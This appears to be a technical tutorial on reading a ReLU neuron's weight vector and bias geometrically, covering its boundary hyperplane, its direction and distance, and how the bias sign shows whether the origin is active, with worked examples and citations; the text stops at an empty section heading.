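# Reading a ReLU neuron's weight and bias geometrically: the direction, distance and active side of its boundary

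## What a ReLU neuron computes and what its boundary is

An artificial neural network is a large function built from many small units called neurons. A common type, the ReLU (rectified linear unit) neuron, takes in a list of numbers, multiplies each by a weight, and adds up the products and one more number, the bias. The neuron outputs the total if it is positive and zero otherwise. "Rectified" refers to this replacement of negative values with zero. Training adjusts the weights and biases until the network does its task well.

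Geometrically, each possible input is a point in space, and a flat boundary divides that space in two. On one side the neuron outputs zero, and on the other its output increases in proportion to the distance from the boundary. The weights and bias determine which way the boundary faces, how far it is from the origin (the point whose coordinates are all zero), and on which side the output is positive.

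Warren McCulloch and Walter Pitts proposed the earliest artificial neurons in 1943. These were threshold units with an all-or-nothing output, and Rosenblatt (1958), in *The Perceptron*, built a theory of learning and memory on a network of similar units. Rectified units became common around 2010, after two papers reported good results with them. Nair and Hinton (2010), in *Rectified Linear Units Improve Restricted Boltzmann Machines*, found that rectified units learned better features for recognising objects and faces than binary units did. Glorot, Bordes and Bengio (2011), in *Deep Sparse Rectifier Neural Networks*, found that deep networks of rectified units trained as well as or better than networks with a smooth S-shaped response.

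### Vectors, lengths and dot products

A vector is an ordered list of numbers. The vector (4, 3) can be drawn as the point four units to the right of the origin and three units up, or as the arrow from the origin to that point. An input is easiest to think of as a point, and a list of weights as an arrow. Real inputs usually have too many entries to draw (a small grey image of 28 by 28 pixels has 784), but the arithmetic is the same.

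By Pythagoras' theorem, the length of a vector is the square root of the sum of its squared entries. For (4, 3) that is √(16 + 9) = 5. The distance between two points is the length of their difference, so (4, 3) and (1, 1), whose difference is (3, 2), are √13 apart, or about 3.6.

The dot product of two vectors of the same size is the number you get by multiplying them entry by entry and adding the results. For example, (2, 1)·(4, 3) = 8 + 3 = 11. It also equals the vectors' lengths multiplied together, times the cosine of the angle between them, so its sign depends only on the angle. It is positive for (2, 1) and (4, 3), which are about 10 degrees apart. For (2, 1) and (−1, 2), which are at a right angle, it is −2 + 2 = 0. For (2, 1) and (−3, 1), which are more than a right angle apart, it is −5.

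### The neuron and its pre-activation

Write x for the input vector, w for the weight vector and b for the bias. The neuron first computes

z = w·x + b

and then outputs max(0, z), the larger of zero and z. The number z is the pre-activation. The neuron is active on an input when z is strictly positive, and inactive otherwise. Hinz and van de Geer (2020), in *Deep ReLU Programming*, use the same definitions and point out that the borderline case is arbitrary: at z = 0 one could just as well count the neuron as active. The output is zero there either way.

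The example throughout is a neuron with two inputs, weight vector w = (3, 4) and bias b = −10. On the input (4, 3) its pre-activation is 3·4 + 4·3 − 10 = 14, so it is active and outputs 14. On (1, 1) the pre-activation is 3 + 4 − 10 = −3, so it is inactive and outputs 0.

The bias is a threshold with its sign reversed. In the example, the neuron outputs zero until the weighted sum w·x exceeds 10, and then it outputs the excess. Some texts put the threshold on the other side of the equation. For instance, Chugg and Jenkins (2023), in *Hyperplane Geometry in Machine Learning*, write the boundary as a·x = c, so their c is −b, or +10 here. The sign convention is the first thing to check when moving between sources, because confusing the conventions puts the boundary on the wrong side of the origin.

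### Why the boundary is flat

The neuron changes from inactive to active where z passes through zero. In the example, if x₁ and x₂ are the two entries of the input, that happens where 3x₁ + 4x₂ = 10. Solving for x₂ gives x₂ = 2.5 − 0.75x₁, a straight line through (2, 1), (−2, 4) and (6, −2).

With one input, the boundary is a single point. For example, a neuron with weight 2 and bias −6 switches at x = 3. With three inputs, the boundary is a plane. If w = (1, 2, 2) and b = −6, its equation is x₁ + 2x₂ + 2x₃ = 6. We can choose x₁ and x₂ freely, and the equation then determines x₃, so the boundary is two-dimensional. In general, one equation removes one degree of freedom, so the boundary for a 784-pixel image has 783 dimensions. A flat set with one dimension fewer than the space around it is called a hyperplane.

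The boundary is flat in the sense that if two different points p and q lie on it, so does the entire straight line through them. This is because z changes at a constant rate along any straight line, so if it is zero at both p and q, it is zero along the whole line.

The weight vector is perpendicular to this boundary. In the example, the arrow from (2, 1) to (−2, 4) runs along the boundary and equals (−4, 3), and (3, 4)·(−4, 3) = −12 + 12 = 0. The same is true of any two points p and q on the boundary. Both w·p and w·q equal −b, so w·(q − p) = 0, and the arrow between them is perpendicular to w. Chugg and Jenkins also give an argument from calculus. The vector w is the gradient of the function w·x, the direction in which it increases fastest, and a gradient is perpendicular to the sets on which its function is constant.

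A neuron has a boundary only if at least one of its weights is nonzero. If every weight is zero, z equals b for every input, so the neuron is active everywhere or nowhere. Hinz and van de Geer exclude this case when they define the hyperplane, and anyone analyzing the neurons of a trained network should exclude it too.

### The two half-spaces

The boundary hyperplane divides the remaining inputs into two open half-spaces, one where z > 0 and one where z < 0. "Open" means that a half-space does not include the boundary. The half-space where z > 0 is the neuron's active side.

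No path leads from one half-space to the other without crossing the boundary. Walk in a straight line from (1, 1) to (4, 3). The pre-activation starts at −3 and rises evenly to 14, so it must be zero somewhere in between, and it is, 3/17 of the way along, near (1.53, 1.35). A winding route would cross somewhere else, but it would have to cross, since z cannot jump from negative to positive. (A line in three-dimensional space, by contrast, is not a hyperplane and separates nothing: one can walk around it.)

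The flat boundary also limits which sets of inputs a single neuron can be active on. If a neuron is active on two inputs, it is active on every input on the straight segment between them. So no choice of weights and bias makes one ReLU neuron active for small and large values of some quantity but inactive for values in between; that pattern takes at least two neurons.

The weight vector points to the active side of the boundary, the half-space where the pre-activation z is positive. Adding w = (3, 4) to the boundary point (2, 1) gives (5, 5), where z is 25, and subtracting w from the same point gives (−1, −3), where z is −25. A step of w always raises z by w·w, the squared length of w, which cannot be negative. Vallin, Larsson and Larson (2023) also set this out in *The Geometric Structure of Fully-Connected ReLU Layers*.

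The boundary line alone does not determine which side is active. A neuron with weights (−3, −4) and bias 10 has the same boundary as the example, since multiplying an equation by −1 does not change its solutions, but it is active on the opposite side. It outputs 3 at (1, 1) and 0 at (4, 3).

A few inputs to the example neuron show how the output varies across the plane:

| Input | w·x | z | Output | State |
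|---|---|---|---|---|
| (4, 3) | 24 | 14 | 14 | active |
| (0, 6) | 24 | 14 | 14 | active |
| (2, 1) | 10 | 0 | 0 | inactive, on the boundary |
| (1, 1) | 7 | −3 | 0 | inactive |
| (−3, 2) | −1 | −11 | 0 | inactive |

The inputs (4, 3) and (0, 6) lie on a line parallel to the boundary, so the neuron gives them the same output. The graph of the output over the plane is flat on one side of the boundary and slopes evenly on the other. The function bends only where these two parts meet, on the neuron's hyperplane. *Toric geometry of ReLU neural networks* (2025) and *Implicit Bias of SGD in Multivariate ReLU Networks* (2026) both start from this fact.

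The inputs (1, 1), just short of the boundary, and (−3, 2), well behind it, both give an output of 0, so you can't tell them apart from the output. On the active side, the output grows with distance from the boundary, whereas the older threshold units give the same output for every input there. Nair and Hinton derived the rectified unit by replacing one binary unit with an infinite series of copies that share the same weights but have increasingly negative biases. They used the rectified unit as an easily computed approximation to the sum of the copies. The copies have parallel boundaries, each further along the weight vector than the last, so the sum roughly counts how many boundaries the input has passed and grows with depth into the active side.

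### Layers

All the neurons in a layer receive the same input vector, but each has its own weights and bias, and therefore its own hyperplane. A layer is usually written as ReLU(Ax + b), where A is a matrix (a table of numbers) with one neuron's weight vector in each row, b is now the list of all the neurons' biases, and the ReLU applies to each entry separately. We can study one neuron by taking its row of A and the matching entry of b.

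The outputs of a layer form a vector, which is the input to the next layer. Hinz and van de Geer work through a small network whose first layer has two neurons, with weights (1, −1) and (1, 1) and no bias. Its second layer has a single neuron, with weights (1, 1) and bias −1. For the input (2, 1), the first-layer pre-activations are 1 and 3. Both are positive, so the layer outputs (1, 3), and the second-layer neuron outputs 1 + 3 − 1 = 3. For the input (−1, 0), both first-layer neurons have pre-activation −1, so the layer outputs (0, 0). The second-layer neuron then has pre-activation −1 and also outputs zero.

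The second-layer neuron is an ordinary ReLU neuron, and its boundary is a straight line in the plane of the numbers it receives. In the plane of the network's original inputs, the same boundary is a line with two kinks, because the neuron receives the first layer's outputs. Reading a deeper neuron's boundary therefore takes extra steps. A first-layer neuron receives the original input directly, so it is on exactly when that input lies in its half-space, as Villani and McBurney (2023) state in *Unwrapping All ReLU Networks*.

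### What the parameters give an interpreter

A ReLU neuron's weights and bias determine exactly which of its possible inputs it is active on, including inputs that no data set contains, and checking any one of them takes a single dot product. People studying what a trained network has learned often run a large set of examples through it instead and look at which ones activate a neuron. This is informative, but a neuron that stays off for the whole set may be on for inputs outside it. Kutomanov (2026), in *Functional Similarity Metric for Neural Networks*, bases a method for comparing networks on the exact description that the weights and bias give, and treats the active half-space as the basic description of what a neuron does.

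The description specifies exactly when the neuron is on, but not how strongly it activates. Weights (6, 8) with bias −20 give the same boundary and active side as the example neuron, but double every output. The description also doesn't show where real inputs fall. Kutomanov uses samples for the actual comparisons, partly because computing how much two such regions overlap is infeasible in hundreds of dimensions, and partly because a sample reflects the inputs that matter for the task. The parameters still give the boundary without sampling error, and one conversion of the raw numbers gives its direction and distance.

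## Convert the weight vector and bias into a direction and a distance

Dividing the weight vector w and the bias b by the length of the weight vector, ‖w‖, gives the boundary's direction and distance. The divided weights form the unit normal, u = w/‖w‖, a vector of length 1 perpendicular to the boundary. The divided bias is the normalised bias, b̂ = b/‖w‖, and its absolute value is the distance from the origin to the boundary. The example neuron has w = (3, 4) and b = −10. Its weight vector has length 5, so u = (0.6, 0.8) and b̂ = −2, and the boundary lies two units from the origin.

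Dividing an equation by a positive number does not change its solutions, so 3x₁ + 4x₂ = 10 and 0.6x₁ + 0.8x₂ = 2 describe the same line. The 2 in the second equation is a distance, though showing this takes a little more work.

### The foot point

Start at the origin and walk along the weight vector. Since w is perpendicular to the boundary, this route meets the boundary at a right angle. Every point on the route is some multiple t of w, and the pre-activation there is t(w·w) + b. It reaches zero at t = −b/(w·w), and since w·w is the squared length of w, the walk arrives at the point

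−bw/‖w‖² = −b̂u.

The foot point is the point on the boundary closest to the origin. It equals tw, where t = −b/‖w‖². For w = (3, 4) and b = −10, t is 10/25 = 0.4 and the foot point is (1.2, 1.6), which lies on the boundary because 3·1.2 + 4·1.6 = 10. Its distance from the origin is |b|/‖w‖, which is 2 here. When the bias is positive, t is negative, so the foot point lies in the direction opposite to the weight vector.

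The foot point is the boundary point closest to the origin. For any other boundary point p, the arrow from the foot point to p runs along the boundary, so it is at a right angle to the arrow from the origin to the foot point. The side from the origin to p is therefore the hypotenuse of a right triangle, which is longer than the side from the origin to the foot point. For example, the foot point is 2 from the origin and p = (2, 1) is 1 from the foot point, so by Pythagoras the squared distance from the origin to p is 4 + 1 = 5.

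Chen and Ge (2023), in *Neural Characteristic Activation Analysis and Geometric Parameterization for ReLU Networks*, use the foot point to track boundaries as a network trains. They write that each foot point determines one boundary, which is true unless the bias is zero. In that case the foot point is the origin, whichever way the boundary faces. Biases commonly start at zero, as they note, so all the foot points in a layer may coincide before training.

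The foot point also doesn't determine which side is active. The reversed neuron, with weights (−3, −4) and bias 10, has the same foot point, (1.2, 1.6). The pair u and b̂ has neither problem. For the reversed neuron, u is (−0.6, −0.8) and b̂ is +2, and the positive sign means the origin is on the active side.

### The distance of any input from the boundary

The same walk works from any input x. Move a distance s against the unit normal, to x − su. Because w·u = ‖w‖, the pre-activation falls by s‖w‖ on the way, and it reaches zero when

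s = (w·x + b)/‖w‖ = u·x + b̂.

The value s is the signed distance of x from the boundary. It is positive on the active side and negative on the inactive side, where x must move in the direction of u to reach the boundary. The input (4, 3) has pre-activation 14 and the weight vector has length 5, so the signed distance is 14/5 = 2.8, and the nearest boundary point is (2.32, 0.76). The input (1, 1) has pre-activation −3 and signed distance −0.6.

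Christopher Bishop's textbook *Pattern Recognition and Machine Learning* derives the same two distances for linear classifiers, which sort inputs by the side of a hyperplane they fall on. Chugg and Jenkins point out that "signed distance" is a loose name, since a distance cannot be negative, and that the quantity is a difference. The dot product u·x measures how far an input extends in the direction u. It is 4.8 for the input (4, 3) and 2 for every point on the boundary, so the signed distance is 4.8 − 2 = 2.8.

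Multiplying the signed distance by ‖w‖ gives the pre-activation, which Vallin and colleagues describe as a scaled signed distance. An active neuron therefore outputs ‖w‖ times the input's distance from the boundary. For (4, 3), the output is 5 × 2.8 = 14. On the active side, ‖w‖ is the slope of the neuron's response, so in this example each unit an input moves directly away from the boundary adds 5 to the output.

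*From Complexity to Clarity* (2023) shows that when a network's weights are optimal for its training data, each neuron's boundary passes through particular training points, and the neuron's output measures how far an input lies from that boundary on the positive side. Ordinary training may not reach such an optimum, but the output can still be read as a distance from the boundary whenever the weight vector is nonzero.

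Reducing ‖w‖, the denominator in the distance formula, puts the boundary further from the training examples only if their pre-activations stay the same. If the weights and bias are both halved, the pre-activation halves along with ‖w‖, so the boundary doesn't move. *Robust Deep Neural Networks Inspired by Fuzzy Logic* (2019) relies on this condition when it uses the formula to explain why penalising large weights might help a network by increasing the distance between the boundary and the training examples.

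### Why raw biases cannot be compared

Here are five neurons before and after conversion:

| Weights | Bias | ‖w‖ | u | b̂ | Foot point |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| (3, 4) | −10 | 5 | (0.6, 0.8) | −2 | (1.2, 1.6) |
| (0.3, 0.4) | −1 | 0.5 | (0.6, 0.8) | −2 | (1.2, 1.6) |
| (30, 40) | −10 | 50 | (0.6, 0.8) | −0.2 | (0.12, 0.16) |
| (6, 8) | −10 | 10 | (0.6, 0.8) | −1 | (0.6, 0.8) |
| (−3, −4) | 10 | 5 | (−0.6, −0.8) | 2 | (1.2, 1.6) |

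The first two neurons have the same boundary, even though their biases are −10 and −1. The first and third both have a bias of −10, but one boundary is ten times as far from the origin as the other. The raw biases in a trained layer therefore don't show which neurons' boundaries are farther from the origin, and a histogram of them may mostly reflect the lengths of the weight vectors.

The normalised bias b̂ ranks neurons by distance, but distance alone is a poor way to identify a neuron. Kutomanov considers sorting neurons by b̂ to match them between two networks, but finds that neurons with nearly equal values swap places after a tiny change in the weights, and that the ordering ignores direction.

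Training need not produce a weight vector of any particular length, because a ReLU network has a scaling symmetry. Multiplying a neuron's weights and bias by a positive number c multiplies its pre-activation by c on every input. It also multiplies the neuron's output by c, since max(0, cz) = c·max(0, z). Dividing the neuron's outgoing weights, which the next layer applies to its output, by c cancels this change, so the network computes the same function as before.

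Suppose the example neuron has an outgoing weight of 2. On the input (4, 3) it outputs 14 and contributes 14 × 2 = 28 to the next layer. Choosing c = 0.1 gives the neuron in the second row of the table, with an outgoing weight of 20. It outputs 1.4 and also contributes 1.4 × 20 = 28. The bias has to be scaled along with the weights, because doubling the weights alone, as in the fourth row, moves the boundary from distance 2 to distance 1. The factor c has to be positive, because a negative factor would swap the active and inactive sides.

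In *Scale redundancy and soft gauge fixing in positively homogeneous neural networks*, Terin (2026) checked the symmetry numerically by training a network with 20 hidden neurons to fit a wavy curve, then rescaling its neurons by random positive factors 200 times. The average change in the output never exceeded about 10⁻¹⁷, which is rounding error.

*Path-conditioned training* (Lebeurrier, Vayer and Gribonval, 2026) shows that, for one neuron with one input, the rescaling preserves the product of the outgoing and incoming weights and the product of the outgoing weight and the bias. A neuron with incoming weight 2, bias −6 and outgoing weight 5 has products 10 and −30, and so does one with incoming weight 1, bias −3 and outgoing weight 10. Both switch on at an input of 3, which is minus the second product divided by the first.

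Activations, like raw biases, change when a neuron is rescaled. Some pruning methods rank neurons by the variance of their outputs over a data set, assuming that a neuron whose output hardly varies is dispensable. Rescaling a neuron by c multiplies this variance by c². *Causal Mechanism Reduction* (2026) points out that rescaling neurons independently can therefore put those with nonzero variance in any order without changing the network's function. Multiplying each variance by the squared length of the neuron's outgoing weight vector makes the ranking independent of rescaling.

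### Normalising a whole network

To convert one neuron for inspection, it is enough to divide and write down the results. Replacing the parameters inside a working network takes more care, because each division has to be made good further on. Kutomanov gives a procedure that runs through the hidden layers (those before the output layer) in order, starting with the first:

1. For each neuron in the layer, compute the length of its weight vector and divide its weights and bias by that length.
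2. In the next layer, multiply every weight that applies to this neuron's output by the same length. Leave the next layer's biases alone.
3. Move on to the next layer and repeat, using the weights as step 2 has left them.

Suppose a first layer contains the example neuron and a second neuron with weights (0, 2) and bias −2. A neuron in the next layer applies weights (0.6, 2) to their outputs and has bias −5. On the input (4, 3), the first layer outputs 14 and 4, so the later neuron's pre-activation is 0.6·14 + 2·4 − 5 = 11.4.

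The first-layer weight vectors have lengths 5 and 2. After step 1, the two neurons output 2.8 and 2, which are the input's distances from their boundaries. Step 2 changes the later neuron's weights to (0.6·5, 2·2) = (3, 4). Its pre-activation is still 3·2.8 + 4·2 − 5 = 11.4. The new weight vector has length 5, so dividing by 5 gives a unit normal of (0.6, 0.8) and a normalised bias of −1, and the factor 5 passes to the next layer.

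The order of the steps affects the result. If we had normalised the later neuron first, its weight vector would have had length about 2.09, and its boundary would have been about 2.4 units from the origin instead of the 1 unit the procedure gives. Both distances are correct, but they are in different coordinates, because rescaling the first layer stretches or shrinks the later neuron's input space. This problem doesn't arise in the first layer, because the network's inputs have a fixed scale. In deeper layers, a distance has meaning only relative to the scaling of the layers before it, and Kutomanov's procedure at least fixes that scaling in the same way for every network.

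Kutomanov does not normalise the output layer. No later layer could compensate for the division, and the size of the outputs usually matters, for instance when the network predicts a price. Many output layers also apply a function, such as the softmax, which turns scores into probabilities, and scaling the input of such a function does not scale its output by the same factor. The output layer's weights are still multiplied by the factors divided out of the last hidden layer.

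A neuron whose weights are all zero has no boundary, and its weight vector can't be divided by its length, which is zero. Kutomanov's procedure leaves such a neuron's parameters unchanged, gives it a scale factor of 1, and marks it for separate treatment.

### Where the slope goes

Normalising removes the slope from the neuron's description. After normalisation, every neuron in the table above has a weight vector of length 1, so u and b̂ don't show that the third neuron responded a hundred times as steeply as the second. In a compensated network, the slope is in the outgoing weights. If the example neuron has slope 5 and an outgoing weight of 2 before normalisation, it has slope 1 and an outgoing weight of 10 afterwards. Terin states the general rule that rescaling a neuron leaves the product of the lengths of its incoming and outgoing weight vectors unchanged. That product is a better measure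 of how strongly a neuron acts on the next layer than either length alone.

Another option is to keep the slope as a separate number. Chen and Ge write a neuron as r·max(0, u·x + b̂), where r is the slope, and train r, b̂ and the angles that determine u in place of the usual weights and bias. This loses no information and uses the same number of parameters. With two inputs, weights of 3 and 4 and a bias of −10 become a direction of about 53 degrees, an offset of −2 and a slope of 5.

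Chen and Ge train these numbers directly because a small change to a short weight vector can greatly change its direction. Adding (0.04, −0.03) to the weights (3, 4) turns the boundary by about half a degree, but adding it to (0.03, 0.04), which points the same way, turns the boundary by 45 degrees. Chen and Ge are concerned with random noise in training, but the problem also affects anyone who reads the weights afterwards. Rounding the weights to save memory, or training for a few more steps, can completely change the unit normal of a neuron with a very short weight vector, so ‖w‖ is worth recording next to u and b̂.

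The discarded length also affects how the network learns. In *Hidden Gauge Controls Feature Specialization in ReLU Networks*, Wang (2026) trained eight neurons without biases to imitate a single target neuron. All eight started with the same direction and contributed equally to the output. When they also had the same balance between incoming and outgoing weights, all eight turned to the target's direction and still contributed equally. Wang then gave one neuron a very short weight vector and a large outgoing weight, and gave the other seven long weight vectors and small outgoing weights, without changing the network's initial function. The one neuron turned to the target's direction and came to produce the whole output, while the contributions of the other seven shrank to zero.

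Those seven neurons still had long weight vectors at the end, with ‖w‖ about 5.7 for each, but their outgoing weights had gone to zero, so they contributed nothing to the output. Ranking the neurons by ‖w‖ would have put these seven at the top.

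## Use the sign of the bias to tell whether the origin is active

At the origin, x = 0, so the pre-activation z = w·x + b equals b. The neuron is active there if b is positive and inactive if b is negative or zero. You can read this from the raw bias, because dividing it by ‖w‖, which is positive, doesn't change its sign.

Chaudhari and Moura (2026), in *Bias-Only Training Dynamics in ReLU Networks*, study networks in which only the biases are trained, and they express the same condition as a threshold on the bias. Apart from scaling constants, a neuron is active on an input x when its bias exceeds −w·x. For the weights (3, 4), this threshold is −24 for the input (4, 3), −7 for (1, 1) and 0 for the origin. The example neuron's bias of −10 exceeds only the first, so the neuron is active on (4, 3) but not on (1, 1) or the origin.

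The sign of the bias also determines whether the neuron is active on inputs near the origin. The boundary is a distance |b̂| from the origin, so every input of length less than |b̂| is on the same side as the origin. The example neuron has b̂ = −2, so it is inactive on every input of length less than 2.

### Positive, negative and zero bias

If b is positive, the origin is on the active side and the neuron's output there is b. The weight vector points into the active side, so the boundary lies from the origin in the direction opposite to u. If b is negative, the origin is on the inactive side and the boundary lies in the direction of u. If b is zero, the boundary passes through the origin and the output there is zero. The neuron counts as inactive at the origin but is active on some inputs arbitrarily close to it.

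Changing the example neuron's bias from −10 to +10 moves the boundary from two units ahead of the origin to two units behind it. The foot point moves from (1.2, 1.6) to (−1.2, −1.6), and the boundary still faces the same way. Only inputs in the four-unit-wide strip between the two boundaries change state. For example, the input (1, 1) has a pre-activation of −3 under the first bias and 17 under the second. The input (4, 3) is outside the strip and is active under both biases.

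*A Depth Hierarchy for Computing the Maximum in ReLU Networks* (2026) uses the positive case in a proof about how deep a network must be to compute the largest of several numbers. The proof first shifts the network so that its inputs surround the origin. Close to the origin, a first-layer neuron with a positive bias is always active, so it outputs w·x + b. Two neurons without biases, with weights w and −w, can replace it if the next layer subtracts the second output from the first and adds b. For example, with w = (3, 4), b = 10 and the input (−1, −1), the original neuron outputs −7 + 10 = 3. The replacements output 0 and 7, and 0 − 7 + 10 is also 3. At (−3, −2), beyond the boundary, the original outputs 0 but the replacement gives −7, so the exchange works only where the original neuron is active.

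### Reversing the bias and reversing the whole neuron

Changing the sign of the bias alone moves the boundary to the other side of the origin. Changing the sign of the weights as well gives the reversed neuron, which has the original boundary and the opposite active side. The four combinations for the example neuron are:

| Weights | Bias | Foot point | Output at the origin | Output at (4, 3) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
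| (3, 4) | −10 | (1.2, 1.6) | 0 | 14 |
| (−3, −4) | 10 | (1.2, 1.6) | 10 | 0 |
| (3, 4) | 10 | (−1.2, −1.6) | 10 | 34 |
| (−3, −4) | −10 | (−1.2, −1.6) | 0 | 0 |

The first two neurons share one boundary and the last two share another. Each pair has one positive and one negative bias, so a boundary's position does not determine the sign of the bias.

This ambiguity is a practical problem when reconstructing a network from its outputs. In *Reverse-Engineering Deep ReLU Networks*, Rolnick and Körding (2019) send chosen inputs to an unknown network and find where its output bends. Fitting a hyperplane to those points gives a first-layer neuron's weights and bias up to a constant factor. A positive factor doesn't change which side of the boundary is active, but a negative one reverses it. Rolnick and Körding determine the sign later, while recovering the next layer. *Beyond Scalar Probes* (2026)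 normalises the recovered weights and bias, and the sign of the bias likewise depends on the sign chosen for the weights.

### Three common sign errors

The normalised bias b̂ is the signed distance of the origin from the boundary, which you can check by setting x = 0 in u·x + b̂. The position of the boundary along u, measured from the origin, is −b̂. For the example neuron, b̂ = −2, so the origin is at −2 relative to the boundary, and the boundary is at +2 relative to the origin. Both numbers describe the same separation, but using −b̂ in place of b̂ reverses the rule for whether the origin is active.

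Kutomanov's paper on comparing networks gives two contradictory versions of the rule. Section 2.4 places the origin in the negative half-space when the normalised bias b̂ is positive, and in the positive half-space when b̂ is negative. In section 4.2, Kutomanov sets x = 0 and correctly concludes the opposite. For example, with u = (0.6, 0.8) and b̂ = 2, the normalised pre-activation at the origin is 2, so the origin is on the positive side. The error may come from the preceding sentence in section 2.4, where Kutomanov describes b̂ as the signed distance from the origin to the hyperplane along the normal. That distance is −b̂, and the rule in section 2.4 would be correct if b̂ did stand for it. The error does not affect the comparison method, which computes u·x + b̂ for each sample and checks whether the result is positive.

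A third error comes from notation. Some texts subtract a threshold instead of adding a bias, so a positive value means that the origin is inactive. This can happen even when the text calls the quantity a bias. Hanin and Rolnick (2019) subtract the bias in *Deep ReLU Networks Have Surprisingly Few Activation Patterns*, so the example neuron's bias would be +10 in their notation. Rolnick's paper with Körding from the same year adds it. When a paper's convention is unclear, putting the zero vector into its formula for the neuron's output shows which sign makes the origin active.

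### With zero bias, only direction decides the state

If b is zero, the pre-activation is just w·x, so multiplying an input by a positive number c multiplies the pre-activation by c and leaves its sign unchanged. With weights (3, 4) and no bias, the pre-activation is 7 at (1, 1), 0.7 at (0.1, 0.1) and 70 at (10, 10). At (1, −1) it is −1, and it is negative at every positive multiple of that input. The neuron is active exactly when the input makes an angle of less than 90 degrees with the weight vector. When it is active, scaling up the input still increases its output.

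When the bias is nonzero, whether a neuron is active can depend on the input's length as well as its direction. The example neuron, with bias −10, is inactive at (1, 1) and active at (2, 2), where the pre-activation is 14 − 10 = 4. It switches at 10/7 times (1, 1), about 2.02 units from the origin, and stays active from there outwards. A neuron with a positive bias is active for all sufficiently short inputs and becomes inactive farther out along directions that point away from its weight vector. Along any direction, a neuron switches at most once, because a straight line can cross a hyperplane only once.

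Hanin and Rolnick prove the zero-bias result for networks of any depth. If every bias is zero, scaling the input by a positive number c scales the network's output by c and leaves every neuron's state unchanged. The sets of inputs that share one on/off pattern are then cones with their tips at the origin. They also plotted these sets for a network that started with very small random biases, and found that the sets looked like cones outside a small radius around the origin. They add that biases grow during training and this radius grows with them.

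Some designers leave out biases for this reason. *Equivariance-based self-supervised learning for audio signal recovery from clipped measurements* (2024) uses a ReLU network without biases to repair recordings whose loudest parts the equipment cut off. The method assumes that a quieter copy of a plausible sound is also plausible, and without biases, scaling down the network's input scales down its output by the same factor. The equipment cuts off sound at a fixed loudness, though, so scaling the original sound doesn't generally scale the repaired recording by the same factor.

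The language model in *Nemotron 3 Nano* (2025) has no biases on its linear layers either. Its neurons square the usual ReLU output, which changes the slope but not the boundary, so every boundary passes through the origin of the neuron's input space. The model also uses RMSNorm, which divides each vector by a positive measure of its size, and this division can't switch a zero-bias neuron on or off. Since the origin is on every neuron's boundary, the sign rule doesn't help tell these neurons apart.

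### What the origin stands for

The sign of the bias shows whether the neuron is active at the origin, the zero vector, but what that input represents depends on the data's encoding. If pixel values run from 0 for black to 1 for white, the origin is an all-black image. If they run from −1 for black to 0 for white, it is an all-white image. Centring the data subtracts its average from every input, so the origin then represents the average input. This may not resemble any real example. The average of many handwritten digits, for instance, is a grey blur.

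Sometimes the input's zero point is a convention, and changing it can change the sign of the bias. Suppose a neuron receives one temperature and should be active above −5 °C. In degrees Celsius, it can have weight 1 and bias +5. In kelvins, which start at absolute zero, the same neuron has weight 1 and bias −268.15. The bias is positive in Celsius because 0 °C is warm enough to activate the neuron, and negative in kelvins because absolute zero is not.

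In general, suppose we move the origin to a point c. An input that used to be x becomes x′ = x − c. Substituting x = x′ + c into the pre-activation gives

z = w·(x′ + c) + b = w·x′ + (b + w·c).

The weights stay the same and the new bias is b′ = b + w·c. This is the old pre-activation at c, because c is now the origin.

For the example neuron, subtracting c = (3, 2) from every input changes the bias from −10 to +7, because w·c = 9 + 8 = 17. The input (4, 3) becomes (1, 1), and its pre-activation is still 7 + 7 = 14. The input (1, 1) becomes (−2, −1), and its pre-activation is still −10 + 7 = −3. Every input keeps the same output and the same signed distance from the boundary. Only the origin has changed sides, from 2 units behind the boundary to 1.4 units in front of it.

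Moving the origin changes each neuron's bias in a layer by a different amount, because each neuron has its own w. Consider a layer with the example neuron and a second neuron with weights (0, 2) and bias −2. Their boundaries cross at (2, 1). Moving the origin to that point sets both biases to zero, moving it to (3, 2) makes them +7 and +2, and moving it to (4, 0) makes them +2 and −2. So the number of positive biases in a layer depends on where the origin is.

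Kindermans, Hooker and colleagues used this compensation in *The (Un)reliability of saliency methods* (2017) to test methods that explain a network's decision by marking the important pixels. They trained a network on handwritten digits with pixel values from 0 to 1. They then made a second network for values from −1 to 0 by changing only the first-layer biases. Each pixel value was 1 lower, so they raised each neuron's bias by the sum of its weights. A neuron with bias −1 and weights summing to 3 would get a bias of +2. The two networks made identical predictions, with 98.3% accuracy.

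Several explanation methods nevertheless marked different pixels for the two networks. One of them, integrated gradients, explains an output by comparing the input with a reference input. Its explanations agreed when the reference was a black image but differed when it was the zero vector, because zero meant black for one network and white for the other. The black-image reference also failed when Kindermans and colleagues shifted the inputs by a checkerboard pattern instead of a constant, because the darkest pixel value no longer corresponded to the original background. Reading the sign of a bias also compares the data with a reference input, and it has the same weakness unless the reference was chosen deliberately.

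### When the sign is informative

The sign of the bias is useful when the zero vector is a meaningful input. The zero vector is the average of centred data, and it may also represent a blank image or a silent recording. In a deeper layer, the origin is the case where every neuron in the previous layer outputs zero, so a neuron with a positive bias is active even without input from that layer.

The sign of the bias is harder to interpret when the data lie far from zero. Sparse autoencoders, auxiliary networks trained to break a model's internal activations into separate concepts, often have this problem. *On the Relationship Between Activation Outliers and Feature Death in Sparse Autoencoders* traces it to a few dimensions of the activations that have consistently large values on all inputs. In many networks, this offset keeps most of the autoencoder's units permanently inactive even before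 training begins. For example, if a neuron has weights (3, 4) and no bias, its boundary passes through the origin. If all its inputs lie within 10 units of (−100, 0), its pre-activation is about −300 at the centre of the data and never rises above −250. The neuron is off for every input, even though its bias is zero.

Sparse autoencoders also differ in where they put the origin. The encoder in *Resurrecting the Salmon* (2025) multiplies the activations by its weights and adds a bias, as in the formula for z. Other encoders first subtract a learned vector from the activations. If that vector is (3, 2), a unit with weights (3, 4) and a bias of +7 is equivalent to the example neuron, which has the same weights and a bias of −10 but no subtraction. The signs of the biases in the two kinds of encoder are comparable only when both use the same origin.

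Normalisation inside a network does not necessarily put the origin at the average input. RMSNorm rescales each vector without subtracting anything, and *Bug or Feature²* (Shvetsov, Serkov and colleagues, 2026) discusses modern architectures that do no centring. If the origin has no useful meaning, we can choose an input c that does, such as the mean of the data, and use the sign of b + w·c to tell whether the neuron is active there. How many other inputs share that state depends on how far c is from the boundary compared with the spread of the data.

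## Measure the boundary against the data the neuron receives

A neuron's active fraction, the share of inputs on which it is active, depends on where the data lie relative to the boundary and how widely they vary in the direction u. The boundary's distance from the origin is not enough to determine it. The example neuron, with weights (3, 4) and bias −10, has its boundary 2 units from the origin. It is active on every input if the inputs all lie within one unit of (4, 3), which is 2.8 units from the boundary on the active side, and on none if they all lie within half a unit of (1, 1), which is 0.6 units from the boundary on the inactive side.

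### The standardised offset

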